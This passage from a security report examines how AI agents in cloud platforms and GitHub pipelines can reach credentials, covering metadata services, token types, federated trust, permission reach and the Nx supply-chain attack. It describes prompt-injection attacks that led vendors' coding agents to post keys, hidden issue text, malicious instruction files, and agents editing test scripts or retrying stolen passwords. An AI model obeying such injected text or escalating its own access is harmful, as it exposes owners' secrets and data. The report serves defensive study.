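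When Sonrai wrote its first article, customers couldn't attach a rule to an individual interpreter to control who could use it. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for November 2026 announce resource control policies, which let an organisation limit access to all its AgentCore resources at once. These policies address part of Sonrai's complaint, but an administrator still has to write them.

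AWS's starter toolkit, a command-line tool for setting up agents, created a much broader problem. In a separate study, Unit 42 found that the toolkit's automatically generated role let one agent read and alter other agents' memories, start any other agent in the account and send code to every interpreter. The role could also download any container image. An attacker who controlled one agent needed a memory identifier to read another agent's memory, and could find it in the other agent's container image. Limiting the role to the agent's own image and memory would have stopped this.

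AWS told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Unit 42 reports no change to the role itself. A warning does little to protect users from an unsafe default, since people use a starter toolkit largely to avoid writing roles themselves.

### Google Vertex AI

Google's Vertex AI agent platform, which its documentation now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, runs customers' agents under a Google-managed account by default. Google calls this account a "service agent", although it is not an AI agent. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese edition of its access guide, explains that the account's permissions determine what the deployed program can reach, regardless of the permissions of the person who created the program. The permissions of Vertex AI's service agents may include reading all the files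 and analytical databases in the customer's project.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a study for the security company XM Cyber, shows how someone with few permissions could use that identity. A user with permission to update an agent could place code in one of its tools. When the tool ran, the code got the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. Those credentials let the user read every chat session, the agents' stored memories and the project's storage.

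The researchers found a shorter route in Ray on Vertex AI, a service for large computing jobs. A user with a supposedly view-only role could open an administrator shell on the cluster's main machine and from there get credentials to read and write storage and databases. Google said both services were working as intended and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary.

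Unit 42 tested the default identity in March 2026 by deploying its own agent. Its report, *Double Agents*, says the agent's credentials gave read access to all the storage in the customer's project. They also allowed downloads of private container images from Google's side of the service, including the software that runs the agents. The token's scopes, which separately limit the Google services it can call, covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. The scopes alone didn't give access to a company's data in those services, because the identity had no permission to open it.

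Google revised its documentation to explain how the platform uses these identities and advised customers to supply their own service account with narrower permissions. It also said its controls prevented the service agent from altering production images, so the researchers could read Google's software but not tamper with what other customers ran.

In both studies of the agent platform, the researchers supplied the code that read the credentials. They did not show that a stranger's text could make an ordinary agent do the same. But the metadata service did not check who wrote the code, so an agent running its own code on that machine would have had the same access. Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber both sell cloud security products, but Google did not dispute their description of how the identity worked.

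Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* states that agents use the Google-managed identity unless the customer specifies another, and that all the agents a customer deploys under a service account share it. Permissions granted for one agent are therefore available to the others.

Google also offers each agent its own identity, a feature that Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes as generally available for this service. An agent with its own identity starts with access to models and to its own logs, sessions and memories, and the customer grants any other access it needs. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that the platform binds the agent's tokens to a certificate in the environment where it runs, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Customers must choose this identity when they create the agent. They can switch off the binding, though Google strongly discourages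 it.

### Defences and their gaps

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from reaching the metadata service, or to switch the service off on machines that don't need it. This is harder if another program on the machine needs the service. Administrators can use a local firewall rule to allow only certain user accounts, and Microsoft offers an optional feature, the Metadata Security Protocol, that can also restrict access by program. Neither method separates an agent from an application if both run under the same account and use the same programs. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to remove a local rule, so the block works best outside the environment that the agent controls.

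Workload identity gives the agent its own role, so it can use the cloud without the machine's role. The agent's role can still be too broad, and any code the agent runs can use it. Google's token binding stops a copied token from working on another machine, but it doesn't stop the agent, or an attacker controlling it, from misusing the token where it is valid. In AWS's setup, the agent can also still use the machine's role unless someone blocks access to it.

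AWS recommends giving an agent's role no more permissions than the users who can invoke it. This prevents those users from gaining permissions through the agent. It protects much less against prompt injection, because an administrator's agent could use permissions as broad as the administrator's to follow a stranger's instructions.

An administrator can also give the machine a role with almost no permissions and put the rest in workload roles. Then it matters much less whether an agent reaches the metadata service. The machine still needs some permissions for its upkeep, and programs that relied on the old role will stop working until someone gives them their own. The machine's role may also accumulate permissions again. BeyondTrust warns that customers often add permissions to AgentCore's default roles for new work, and anyone who can run commands there can then use them. A nearly empty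 role also doesn't protect a database if its password is in a file on the same machine.

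## Repository integrations and build pipelines

An agent can affect a company's cloud account without running in it or finding a key to it. Many companies test and deploy code automatically whenever it changes. If an agent can change that code, the build pipeline may run the change with credentials that nobody gave the agent. What the agent can reach then depends on its access to the code host and on the pipeline's credentials.

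### Four kinds of repository token

An agent usually connects to GitHub with one of four kinds of token. A developer can create two of them, the older "classic" personal token and the newer fine-grained one. A GitHub app, a program registered with GitHub under its own identity, gets an installation token. GitHub also issues a token to each job in a pipeline.

| Token | Whose permissions it carries | Repositories covered | Lifetime | Who can cut it off |
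|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | The developer's, limited by broad scopes | All that the developer can access | Until the expiry date, if the developer sets one | The developer; an organisation can bar classic tokens from its repositories |
| Fine-grained personal token | The developer's, limited to selected permissions | Selected repositories of one owner | Set by the developer, within any limit the organisation imposes | The developer; an organisation can end the token's access to its repositories |
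| App installation token | The app's | Those chosen when the owner installed the app | One hour | The app; the owner can also suspend or remove the app |
| Job token | The job's, set in the pipeline's file or the repository's defaults | The repository that runs the job | Until the job ends | It expires by itself; a maintainer can cancel the job |

A GitHub App's installation tokens are short-lived, but the app's private key can be used to request new ones, so an intruder who copies the key keeps access until someone replaces it. One installation can also serve many people. A colleague with read-only access to a repository could ask the agent to change it, and GitHub would allow the change because the app has permission to make it. The agent's operator therefore has to check what the colleague is allowed to do.

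Parkinson and colleagues counted about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, for a classic token with only the "repo" scope. The number of tools matters less than which repositories the token can reach. In one reported attack, an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

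### How write access to code becomes more

Suppose an agent is allowed to change code in one repository but has no cloud permissions. The repository has a workflow (GitHub's term for a file that defines pipeline jobs) that tests the code and deploys it with a cloud key. The owner has stored the key as a pipeline secret, which GitHub never displays again but supplies to jobs that reference it. Anyone who can push a branch to the repository can normally write a job that uses the secret, so the agent can reach the cloud account.

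GitHub requires a separate permission to edit workflow files through an app or a personal token. This gives limited protection because workflows run other files. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. About 105,000 of them ran scripts kept in the repository. Anyone who edits such a script changes what the pipeline does, even if the workflow file stays the same. An agent can do this without being misled by an outsider. If it edits a test script to make a failing test pass, it also changes a program that may run in the same environment as the deployment key.

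The same study found that any step of a job could read a secret meant for another step. GitHub replied that this was intentional and that it planned to restrict the access later. Until a code host separates steps reliably, it is safest to assume that everything in a job can read all of that job's secrets.

Some repository owners run jobs on their own machines, which GitHub strongly discourages for public repositories. Koishybayev and colleagues found at least 565 public repositories that did so, and 292 of them ran jobs in response to pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change. If the machine is in the company's cloud, a job may also be able to get the machine's role from the metadata service.

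GitHub restricts pull requests from outsiders, who normally work in a fork, their own copy of the repository. A workflow started by a fork's pull request usually gets a read-only token and no secrets. Owners can choose a different trigger that supplies the secrets, and 3.5 per cent of the repositories in the study used it. Owners who run an automated reviewer have a reason to choose this trigger, because the agent needs a secret key to use its paid model.

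This restriction doesn't apply to workflows that start from a new issue, which is a report or request that a user files on a project. These workflows run the repository's own code, so GitHub lets them use the repository's secrets. That rule was reasonable for fixed programs, which treat the issue's text as data if they are written carefully, but an agent may treat the text as an instruction.

### Federated trust

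A pipeline can deploy to the cloud without a stored key. The cloud account's administrator creates a role and configures the provider to accept identities that GitHub signs, an arrangement known as federated trust. It works in four steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for a signed token that states facts about the job, such as its repository, its branch and the event that started it.
2. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
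3. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the facts with the conditions on the role.
4. If they match, the provider returns temporary credentials for the role.

Workload identity in Kubernetes follows the same pattern, with the cluster as the signer. Federated trust relies on the conditions on the role to restrict access, whereas a stored key relied on secrecy. GitHub signs tokens for all its customers' jobs, so a role that accepts any token with GitHub's signature is open to anyone who can run a job on GitHub. A condition that names only the company's organisation admits every repository in it, including an abandoned experiment that an agent may edit freely. If the condition names one repository but no branch, anyone who can run a suitable job on any of its branches can take on the role.

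A narrower condition can name the main branch, which helps only if every change to that branch requires review. It can also name a deployment environment, a GitHub setting that can make a job wait for a particular person's approval. Loose conditions are a practical danger, since attackers known as UNC6426 have abused federated trust to move from GitHub into a company's cloud.

A workflow must give a job permission to request the signed token, but any code in that job can then make the request, much as any program on a cloud machine can call the metadata service. Replacing the stored key with federated trust therefore doesn't protect the cloud account from a misled agent running in the deployment job.

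### Strangers' text beside the repository's secrets

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue or open a pull request on a public repository. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes several kinds of agent that read this material. Triage agents label and sort new issues, review agents comment on pull requests, and coding agents make the changes an issue requests. Some agents run inside a pipeline job, where they have access to a shell and an environment that often contains tokens and secrets.

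Such an agent becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, when a stranger's issue misleads it. A maintainer who reads the same issue in a browser may miss the misleading text, because GitHub's formatting allows text that the page doesn't display. Most agents receive the unformatted version, which includes it.

An attacker may be able to make a workflow run commands even if its model has no tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines a template from GitHub's official workflow collection that summarises new issues. The template sent the issue's text to a model and inserted the model's answer into a shell command that posted it as a comment. A stranger who could steer the answer could make the job run a different command. If the template had passed the answer to the command strictly as data, the stranger could have affected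 only the comment's wording.

### Guan's tests of three vendors' agents

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published tests in which agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leaked credentials from their environments. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the work beyond Anthropic's agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Guan called the method "Comment and Control" because both the instructions and the stolen credentials travel through GitHub. The attacker needs no server, and a network filter can't block GitHub without stopping the agent from posting its work there.

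Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests for security flaws. It placed each pull request's title in the model's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands with access to all of the job's environment variables. When Guan put an instruction in a title, the agent published the Anthropic key and the job token in a comment, as if they were a security finding.

Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues, and an issue and its comments misled the agent into posting its Gemini key publicly. In both this case and the Anthropic one, the agent ran commands in the same job that held the credentials. The Anthropic attack, as Guan built it, required the agent to have a shell.

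GitHub's Copilot agent starts work on an issue only when somebody assigns the issue to it. Guan hid his instruction in text that the page didn't display, so the person assigning the issue would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub had also added a filter on environment variables, a scan for secrets in the agent's changes and a network firewall, but the agent still put four credentials into a pull request. All three protections left the credentials on the machine where the agent ran commands. Removing the credentials from that machine would have been a more dependable defence.

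The vendors judged the findings differently. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used and expanded its security guidance, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent evidence from the agent's code, GitHub reopened it, paid $500 and described the exposure as an architectural limitation.

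Guan objects that blocking one command leaves others that do the same thing. He recommends listing the tools an agent may use and refusing the rest, which is sound advice for a reviewer that only needs to read code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the companies published an advisory or an entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws. So people running older versions might not have known they needed to act. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that in March GitHub had announced plans to limit which jobs can use a secret and to add a firewall for pipeline jobs.

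These demonstrations by researchers don't show how often attackers have done the same. Guan acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from fork pull requests by default, so an outsider's pull request is dangerous mainly where the owner has relaxed that rule.

### Default workflows and instruction files

Novee, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, found critical flaws in repositories that belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran the companies' own default configurations. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the results, which Novee presented at the Black Hat security conference in August. A single issue filed by an untrusted person could lead to stolen credentials, code running in the pipeline and tampering with software that other people install. The three companies had set up these workflows themselves,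 so customer carelessness can't explain the flaws.

A larger set of tests shows that much depends on how text reaches the agent. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attack scenarios in temporary GitHub repositories against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every vendor's agent failed against at least one high-severity attack. For Google's agent, the researchers had changed the trigger to let pull requests from forks use secrets, so its results are less representative of default setups.

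Most of the nine models tested resisted instructions in a pull request's description, but far fewer resisted when the pull request added an instruction file for the agent. The workflow fetched the contributor's version of the project, and the agent loaded the file as guidance from the repository's owner, although nobody had accepted the change. Seven models followed both malicious files tested, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed neither. Loading instruction files only from the owner's approved branch would prevent this attack regardless of the model.

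The researchers ran each scenario five times. Five failures in a row are consistent with an attack that works up to 43 per cent of the time, so the resistant models may be less safe than their scores suggest. Still, live testing on GitHub found 14 working attacks, of which the best of three simulated benchmarks identified four, because the simulations left out details such as where a job stores its token.

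Many workflows may be exposed. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referred to Google's, though not all of these workflows accept text from strangers.

### Read-only defaults

A misled agent can do less damage if its job token can only read. Koishybayev and colleagues found that GitHub workflows could write to the repository by default, even when a comment on an issue had started them. GitHub kept this default for years, whereas GitLab's pipelines could not write to the code unless a developer arranged it.

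Their study is the source of the often-repeated figure that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had excessive permissions. That percentage is the share of workflows that specified no permissions and so kept the default. Only about 900 specified any, and 62 per cent of those were set to read-only access.

The figure looks worse than it is for two reasons. GitHub had introduced the permissions setting only in April 2021, and the study drew its repositories from activity up to July of that year. The researchers also found repositories through activity from GitHub's workflow bot, a method that favours projects whose workflows need to write something. The study is strong evidence that developers keep the default they are given, but it can't show that 99.8 per cent of the workflows could have done without write access.

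In 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for workflows in new organisations and in new repositories owned by personal accounts, but left existing settings unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2 per cent of the workflows it analysed still declared no permissions. It treats all of these as having write access, which overstates the problem where the newer default applies. An administrator can make read-only the default for the whole organisation and grant individual jobs more access where they need it.

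A read-only repository token doesn't restrict a build job's other credentials, so an agent without permission to change code may still be able to read a cloud key in the same job.

### Separating the reader from the secrets

The agent that reads strangers' text can run in a job with a read-only token and no deployment keys. For issue triage, it would return one label from a fixed list. A second job, which contains no agent and never receives the issue's text, would check that the label is on the list and apply it with a token that can write to issues. A stranger could still cause an issue to be mislabelled but could not obtain the write token. The work has to be split between jobs because steps within a job may share secrets.

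This method works well when the answer is short and predictable. A summary, as in GitHub's template, can carry a stranger's text into the second job, so that job must treat it as data. The method works poorly for an agent that writes code, because the pipeline will run that code. The reading job also usually needs a key for the language model, and Google's agent leaked its key in Guan's test. A spending limit on the key reduces the damage from a leak.

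Isbarov and colleagues tested simpler protections against nine attacks made through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still do five legitimate review tasks. With no protection, all nine attacks worked. When the workflow was stopped from saving its job token among the project's files, six attacks still worked and the agent could still do every legitimate task. When they also restricted the agent's tools and removed instruction files, two attacks still worked and one legitimate task failed. One of those two attacks persuaded the reviewer to approve a bad change, and the other ran up the owner's bill for the model.

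Accepting pull requests only from trusted authors stopped all nine, but outside contributors then got no automated review. An open-source project that adopted the agent to help with outsiders' contributions would lose much of the benefit.

### Review before a pipeline runs

GitHub can hold a workflow from a first-time contributor until a maintainer approves it. Koishybayev and colleagues note that an attacker can get past this check by first earning trust with a useful change. Requiring approval for every outside contributor prevents this but creates more work. Isbarov and colleagues add that an approval requirement removes the danger only if the maintainer refuses. Once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same credentials.

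The maintainer therefore has to check any material that can change the run, including test scripts, instruction files and text hidden on the page. The approval should also cover one fixed version, so the contributor can't alter it afterwards. Issues need a separate arrangement because GitHub's hold applies to pull requests. A project can make its agent wait until a maintainer adds a label, but Guan's Copilot test shows that this achieves little if the maintainer doesn't see the hidden text in the issue.

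A second review can come just before deployment. With a protected environment, GitHub withholds the deployment secrets until a designated person approves the job. This also limits an agent that exceeds its task without being misled, because it can no longer get the secrets by changing a script on its own branch. The approver should be a person, because an AI reviewer can be misled. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' tests, a contributor's instruction file caused Claude to overlook a security flaw that it had reported when the file was absent.

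## Permissions that are dangerous in combination

An agent that can edit a test script may be able to use a deployment key if the pipeline that runs the script holds one. Both the edit permission and the pipeline's key are ordinary, so a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can approve each one without noticing the risk. To catch it, the reviewer has to trace what further access each permission could give the agent.

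### A formal definition of reach

Credentials open resources, and resources often contain further credentials. An agent's reach is everything it can get to once repeating this adds nothing new. Taking each permission as one operation on one resource, a reviewer can build up the reach in rounds:

1. Start with P₀, the permissions that the agent's own credentials carry.
2. Find every credential that someone with the permissions in P₀ could read, request or create. Add the permissions those credentials carry, and call the larger set P₁.
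3. Do the same with P₁ to get P₂, and continue.
4. Stop at the first round that adds nothing. The set at that point is the agent's reach.

If the account has a fixed number of permissions, the process must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one. It never removes a permission, so it ignores expiry. A token that works only on Monday and a password that appears on Tuesday both count, even if the agent could never use them together. The result may therefore overstate the agent's access, which is safer in a security review than understating it.

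An agent can get some credentials with a single permission, such as permission to read a settings file that contains a password. Other steps take two permissions. To log in to a database, for example, an agent may need to both read the password and connect to the network where the database runs. An agent with both permissions can then reach something that neither leads to alone. If every step took only one permission, the agent could reach only what each permission leads to separately, and a reviewer could examine them one at a time, as long as they followed each one to the end.

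In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. Under this definition, an agent with an administrator's key has not escalated until it uses the key. The definition suits a monitor that checks an agent's calls as it makes them, although they acknowledge that the minimum set of actions is often unknown in advance. They also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them, which leaves out an agent that exceeds its task on its own. Calculating what an agent can reach covers that case too, and a reviewer can do it before the agent starts.

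### A worked example

Suppose a company gives an agent a token that lets it change code in 12 repositories. One of those repositories has a pipeline that can take on a deployment role in the company's cloud account. That role can create new roles with any permissions, including access to the account's 3 databases and 40 stored secrets.

| Round | What the agent gains | Repositories, databases and secrets in total |
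|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 repositories, from its token | 12 |
| 1 | The deployment role, through one repository's pipeline | 12 |
| 2 | A new role with wide permissions, which the deployment role creates | 12 |
| 3 | 3 databases and 40 stored secrets | 55 |

The agent's permission list contains 12 resources, but the agent can reach at least 55, and probably more, because many of the 40 secrets will be credentials for something else. The total doesn't change in the first two rounds, so a reviewer who stopped at the deployment role would have found only a role for deploying software.

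If an administrator limits the deployment role to updating one service, the agent can still get the role through the pipeline but can use it only to update that service. The agent's reach falls to 13, although its token hasn't changed and the company can still deploy its software.

The figure of 13 is correct only if the service gives the agent access to nothing else. Whoever updates a service chooses the code it runs, and that code runs with the service's credentials. If the service uses one of the databases, the agent can reach that database too.

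The number of resources an agent can reach shows how much the permission list leaves out, but it is only a crude measure of how much damage the agent could do. One repository may contain only documentation, while one database may contain every customer's records.

### Five combinations to look for

An agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send data out, so each permission looks acceptable alone. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, in which one app can read the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another app that has internet access. A single agent often has both permissions, and text written by a stranger can lead it to use them together. Parkinson and colleagues call the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta", and attribute the danger to what an agent has access to rather than to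 any one call.

They propose a rule that forbids an agent from having all three in the same session. Taking away the agent's access to the private data halfway through would not be enough, because the data may still be in the text it is working from. The rule therefore counts everything the agent has held since the session began.

Permission to create a branch is also dangerous in combination with permission to start a pipeline, because an agent with both may be able to run unreviewed code with the pipeline's credentials. Each permission looks safe on its own because the team can decline to merge the branch, and the pipeline normally runs code that the team has reviewed.

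An agent that can both create roles and attach permissions to them can create an administrator role for itself. Each permission looks harmless alone, since a new role has no permissions until somebody attaches some, and attaching permissions to a role seems safe if the agent can't use that role. But the permission to attach is dangerous by itself if it covers the role the agent already has, because the agent can give that role more permissions.

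Anyone who has a signing key can make a token for any user or program whose tokens a service checks with that key. A service that accepts these tokens is working as intended, because they are correctly signed. The key itself doesn't open any files or databases, and the agent's permission list may show only the key when it should show all those identities. The same is true of permission to issue tokens for other accounts. As with a GitHub app's private key, token expiry gives little protection.

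The last combination is permission to read a secret and the storage of many credentials in that one secret. The permission looks minor, and each credential may have a good reason to exist, but anyone who can read the secret gets all of them. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, one stored secret contained 136 keys.

A single exposed password can be enough to take over valuable accounts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a 2025 attack on a cryptocurrency company, which it attributes with moderate confidence to a North Korean state-sponsored group. The intruders found a database password in the environment variables of a program that managed customer information. They used it to reset the passwords and second-factor settings of several high-value accounts, then withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency. If the program had logged in to the database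 with short-lived tokens tied to its own identity, there would have been no stored password to find. The report doesn't describe the attackers using an AI agent.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm. (Google Cloud dates the original exploit to 24 August.) Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives Nx's own account and traces the attack to three conditions:

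- A workflow that checked the titles of pull requests ran with the repository's own permissions, even when the pull request came from an outsider. It also inserted the title into a shell command without making it safe.
- The repository's job tokens could write, because the repository was older than GitHub's read-only default.
- Maintainers could start the publishing workflow by hand, which meant that a program with the right token could start it too.

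Many projects have a write token or a workflow that people can start by hand. At Nx, these two conditions made the unsafe title check, already a flaw in itself, much worse. The attackers exploited the check to get the job's write token, used the token to create a branch with an altered script, and started the publishing workflow on that branch. The publishing job had Nx's npm key, and the script sent the key to the attackers.

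A read-only job token would have stopped them from creating the branch. If the publishing workflow had accepted only the main branch, or had required a person's approval, they couldn't have used it to get the npm key.

Nx has since replaced the stored key with federated trust between its pipeline and npm, and now requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. The approval probably matters more, because a script inside the publishing job might still be able to use the trusted connection.

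Nx's pipeline attaches a signed record of origin to its packages. The malicious versions had no such record, which helped Nx identify them, but people could still install them from npm for four hours. When a developer installed one, a script collected credentials from the machine and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. Datadog Security Labs reports that this exposed more than 2,000 distinct secrets, and that attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

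The malware also tried to run AI agents already on the developer's machine, such as Claude and Gemini. Google Cloud found that the malware prompted the tool to search for settings files and list their locations. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security company Socket on AI assistants: "Any tool capable of invoking them inherits their reach."

This is a serious danger when an assistant has connections that the malware lacks, for example to the developer's email. Here the malware already ran under the developer's account and could read the same files itself. Socket also argues that security software has more trouble recognising instructions in ordinary language than conventional malicious code, which may better explain why the malware used the assistant. The published accounts don't show that the assistant found anything an ordinary file search would have missed.

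### From one stolen token to administrator rights

One infected machine belonged to an employee of a company Google Cloud doesn't name. The Nx Console plugin in the employee's code editor triggered an update that ran the malware. The malware took the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public repository. The unknown group behind the malware first used the token later that day.

Google Cloud attributes the rest of the attack to UNC6426. It proceeded as follows:

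1. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 explored the company's GitHub account with the stolen token. It ran a tool that extracts secrets by adding pipelines of its own, and obtained the credentials of a service account.
2. On the third day, it used the service account to take on a deployment role in the company's AWS account through federated trust.
3. The role had permission to create other roles. UNC6426 used it to deploy a set of cloud resources whose only purpose was to create a new role with full administrator rights.
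4. As an administrator, UNC6426 read files in the company's storage, deleted production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed all the company's internal repositories and made them public.

UNC6426 went from a stolen token to full administrator rights in less than 72 hours. The company detected the activity three days after the infection and soon removed the attackers' access.

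The attack resembles the worked example because the token gave access to a pipeline, the pipeline gave access to a deployment role, and that role could create an administrator. After the malware had taken the token, the attackers didn't need to bypass AWS's or GitHub's access checks, since each credential had the permissions they used. The only attempt to use AI that Google Cloud reports was during the search of the employee's machine, so the case is much better evidence about combined permissions than about what AI agents can do.

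### Which defence would have cut each link

Most of the defences below are Google Cloud's recommendations. The condition on federated trust follows from how such trust works.

| Link in the attack | What would have cut it | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| The update runs the malware | Blocking install scripts, or running them in a sandbox | Malicious code elsewhere in the package could run later |
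| The malware reads the token | Keeping the token in an encrypted store | The malware might ask a logged-in tool to act for it |
| The token opens the company's pipelines | A short-lived token for selected repositories | The attackers could misuse those repositories until the token expired |
| The service account obtains the deployment role | A role that accepts only reviewed code or an approved job | A reviewer might approve a malicious change |
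| The deployment role creates an administrator | Removing its permission to create roles and attach permissions | The attackers could damage the services that the role deploys |
| The administrator reads and deletes data | A separate limit on who can reach the data, and from where | Someone inside the limit could still misuse the data |

Removing the role's permission to create an administrator looks like the best single change. It would have prevented the largest increase in access, even if the attackers had reached the role another way. Google Cloud estimates that this change would have significantly delayed or blocked the attack. If a deployment occasionally needs a new role, a second person can approve that permission temporarily.

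Google Cloud also advises that a role that only maintains existing infrastructure should be able to update sets of cloud resources but not create new sets. In AWS, this restriction is weak by itself because an update can add new resources to an existing set. The role must also lose its permission to create other roles.

The limit around the data must be set from outside the account the attackers controlled. Otherwise an administrator might be able to remove it.

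An alert could also have helped. A pipeline's account rarely has a good reason to create an administrator, so the owner can treat that event as an emergency without many false alarms.

All these judgements come from hindsight, and Google sells some of the products it recommends. Nobody repeated the attack with one of its steps blocked. The sequence of permissions still makes some effects clear. A role without permission to create roles couldn't have created this administrator, whatever else the attackers might have tried.

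### When a computer can calculate reach

The worked example ends after three rounds because it contains a fixed set of resources. An agent that can create roles, tokens and repositories may keep adding new ones, so the rounds may never end. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that the ability to create new resources can make it impossible, in general, to work out what access is reachable.

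Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A protection system also has a finite set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it can enter or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before.

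No algorithm can answer this question for every protection system. The proof constructs a protection system that behaves like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each row represents one square of the tape, and the rights in that row record the symbol on it. Creating a row makes the tape longer. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

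In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result stands. They also proved that result for the question that matters most for an agent, which is whether a particular program can get a particular right to a particular resource. The question remains undecidable even if deletion is banned and rights only accumulate, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

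Harrison and colleagues cautioned that their result only rules out a single method that works for all systems. Somebody may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. If no command can create a row or column, an algorithm can decide whether the system is safe, although in the worst case its running time would probably grow exponentially with the size of the system. If nobody can delete rights either, the calculation of reach has to end, and a computer can do it quickly for any fixed set of commands.

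Safety can sometimes be decided even when programs can create new items. *Foundational Results* describes the take-grant model, a system Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, whose safety a computer can decide in time proportional to the system's size. The model is a graph in which arrows show who has which rights over what. A program with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has. A program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Programs can also create new items and give up rights.

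Permission to read another program's credentials works much like "take" in the take-grant model, and permission to attach permissions to a role works somewhat like "grant". Access questions can be answered quickly in this model because it has only a few fixed rules. A cloud provider's rules are more complicated. For example, they may allow only jobs on the main branch to use a role, a condition that the basic take-grant rules cannot express directly.

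A reviewer can usually avoid the hard case by working from a snapshot of the account. The reviewer can assume that anyone who can create roles already has every permission they could give to a new one, rather than simulating every role an agent might create. In the worked example, this puts the databases and secrets within reach as soon as the agent gets the deployment role. This method may overstate the agent's access if another rule would block the new role, but the calculation always finishes.

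In practice, missing information is a bigger problem than undecidability. A calculation based only on the cloud account's permission list would miss a database whose password is in a project file.

### Why many cheap attempts matter

An agent can look for these missing links itself. Suppose it finds some passwords and tries each on a service that password was not meant for, and that each attempt has an illustrative 2 per cent chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

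The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 18 per cent after ten attempts, 50 per cent after 35 and 98 per cent after 200. A person might give up after ten failures, but an agent can easily keep going. GitGuardian found so many secrets on developers' machines that the agent may not run out of candidates quickly. If an owner removed half of the 200 candidates, the agent's chance of success would fall only to about 87 per cent.

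This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. One administrator may have set up all the services from the same template, or one network rule may protect all of them. Suppose the 200 candidates fall into 10 groups, and all the links in a group either work or fail together. Trying all 200 is then no better than trying one from each group, and the chance of success is 18 per cent again. If all 200 depend on a single setting, the chance stays at 2 per cent however many the agent tries.

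On average, 4 of the 200 links work in each of these cases. If the links are independent, almost every company has a few that work. If a single shared setting controls them all, none work at 98 per cent of companies and all 200 work at the rest. A shared template can therefore protect a company well, but a mistake in it is much more serious.

An agent can also learn from its failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the Azure Key Vault case, for example, the attacker's agent corrected its failed requests and gained access. The simple formula would treat those requests as independent attempts with the same chance of success.

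Failed attempts also give the owner a chance to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of getting the agent locked out. The agent then succeeds before the lockout only about 17 per cent of the time, even with unlimited attempts. If the chance of a lockout is 1 per cent, the agent succeeds about 67 per cent of the time. The lockout has to be automatic, because an agent can make hundreds of further attempts before a person reads the alert.

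## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test case

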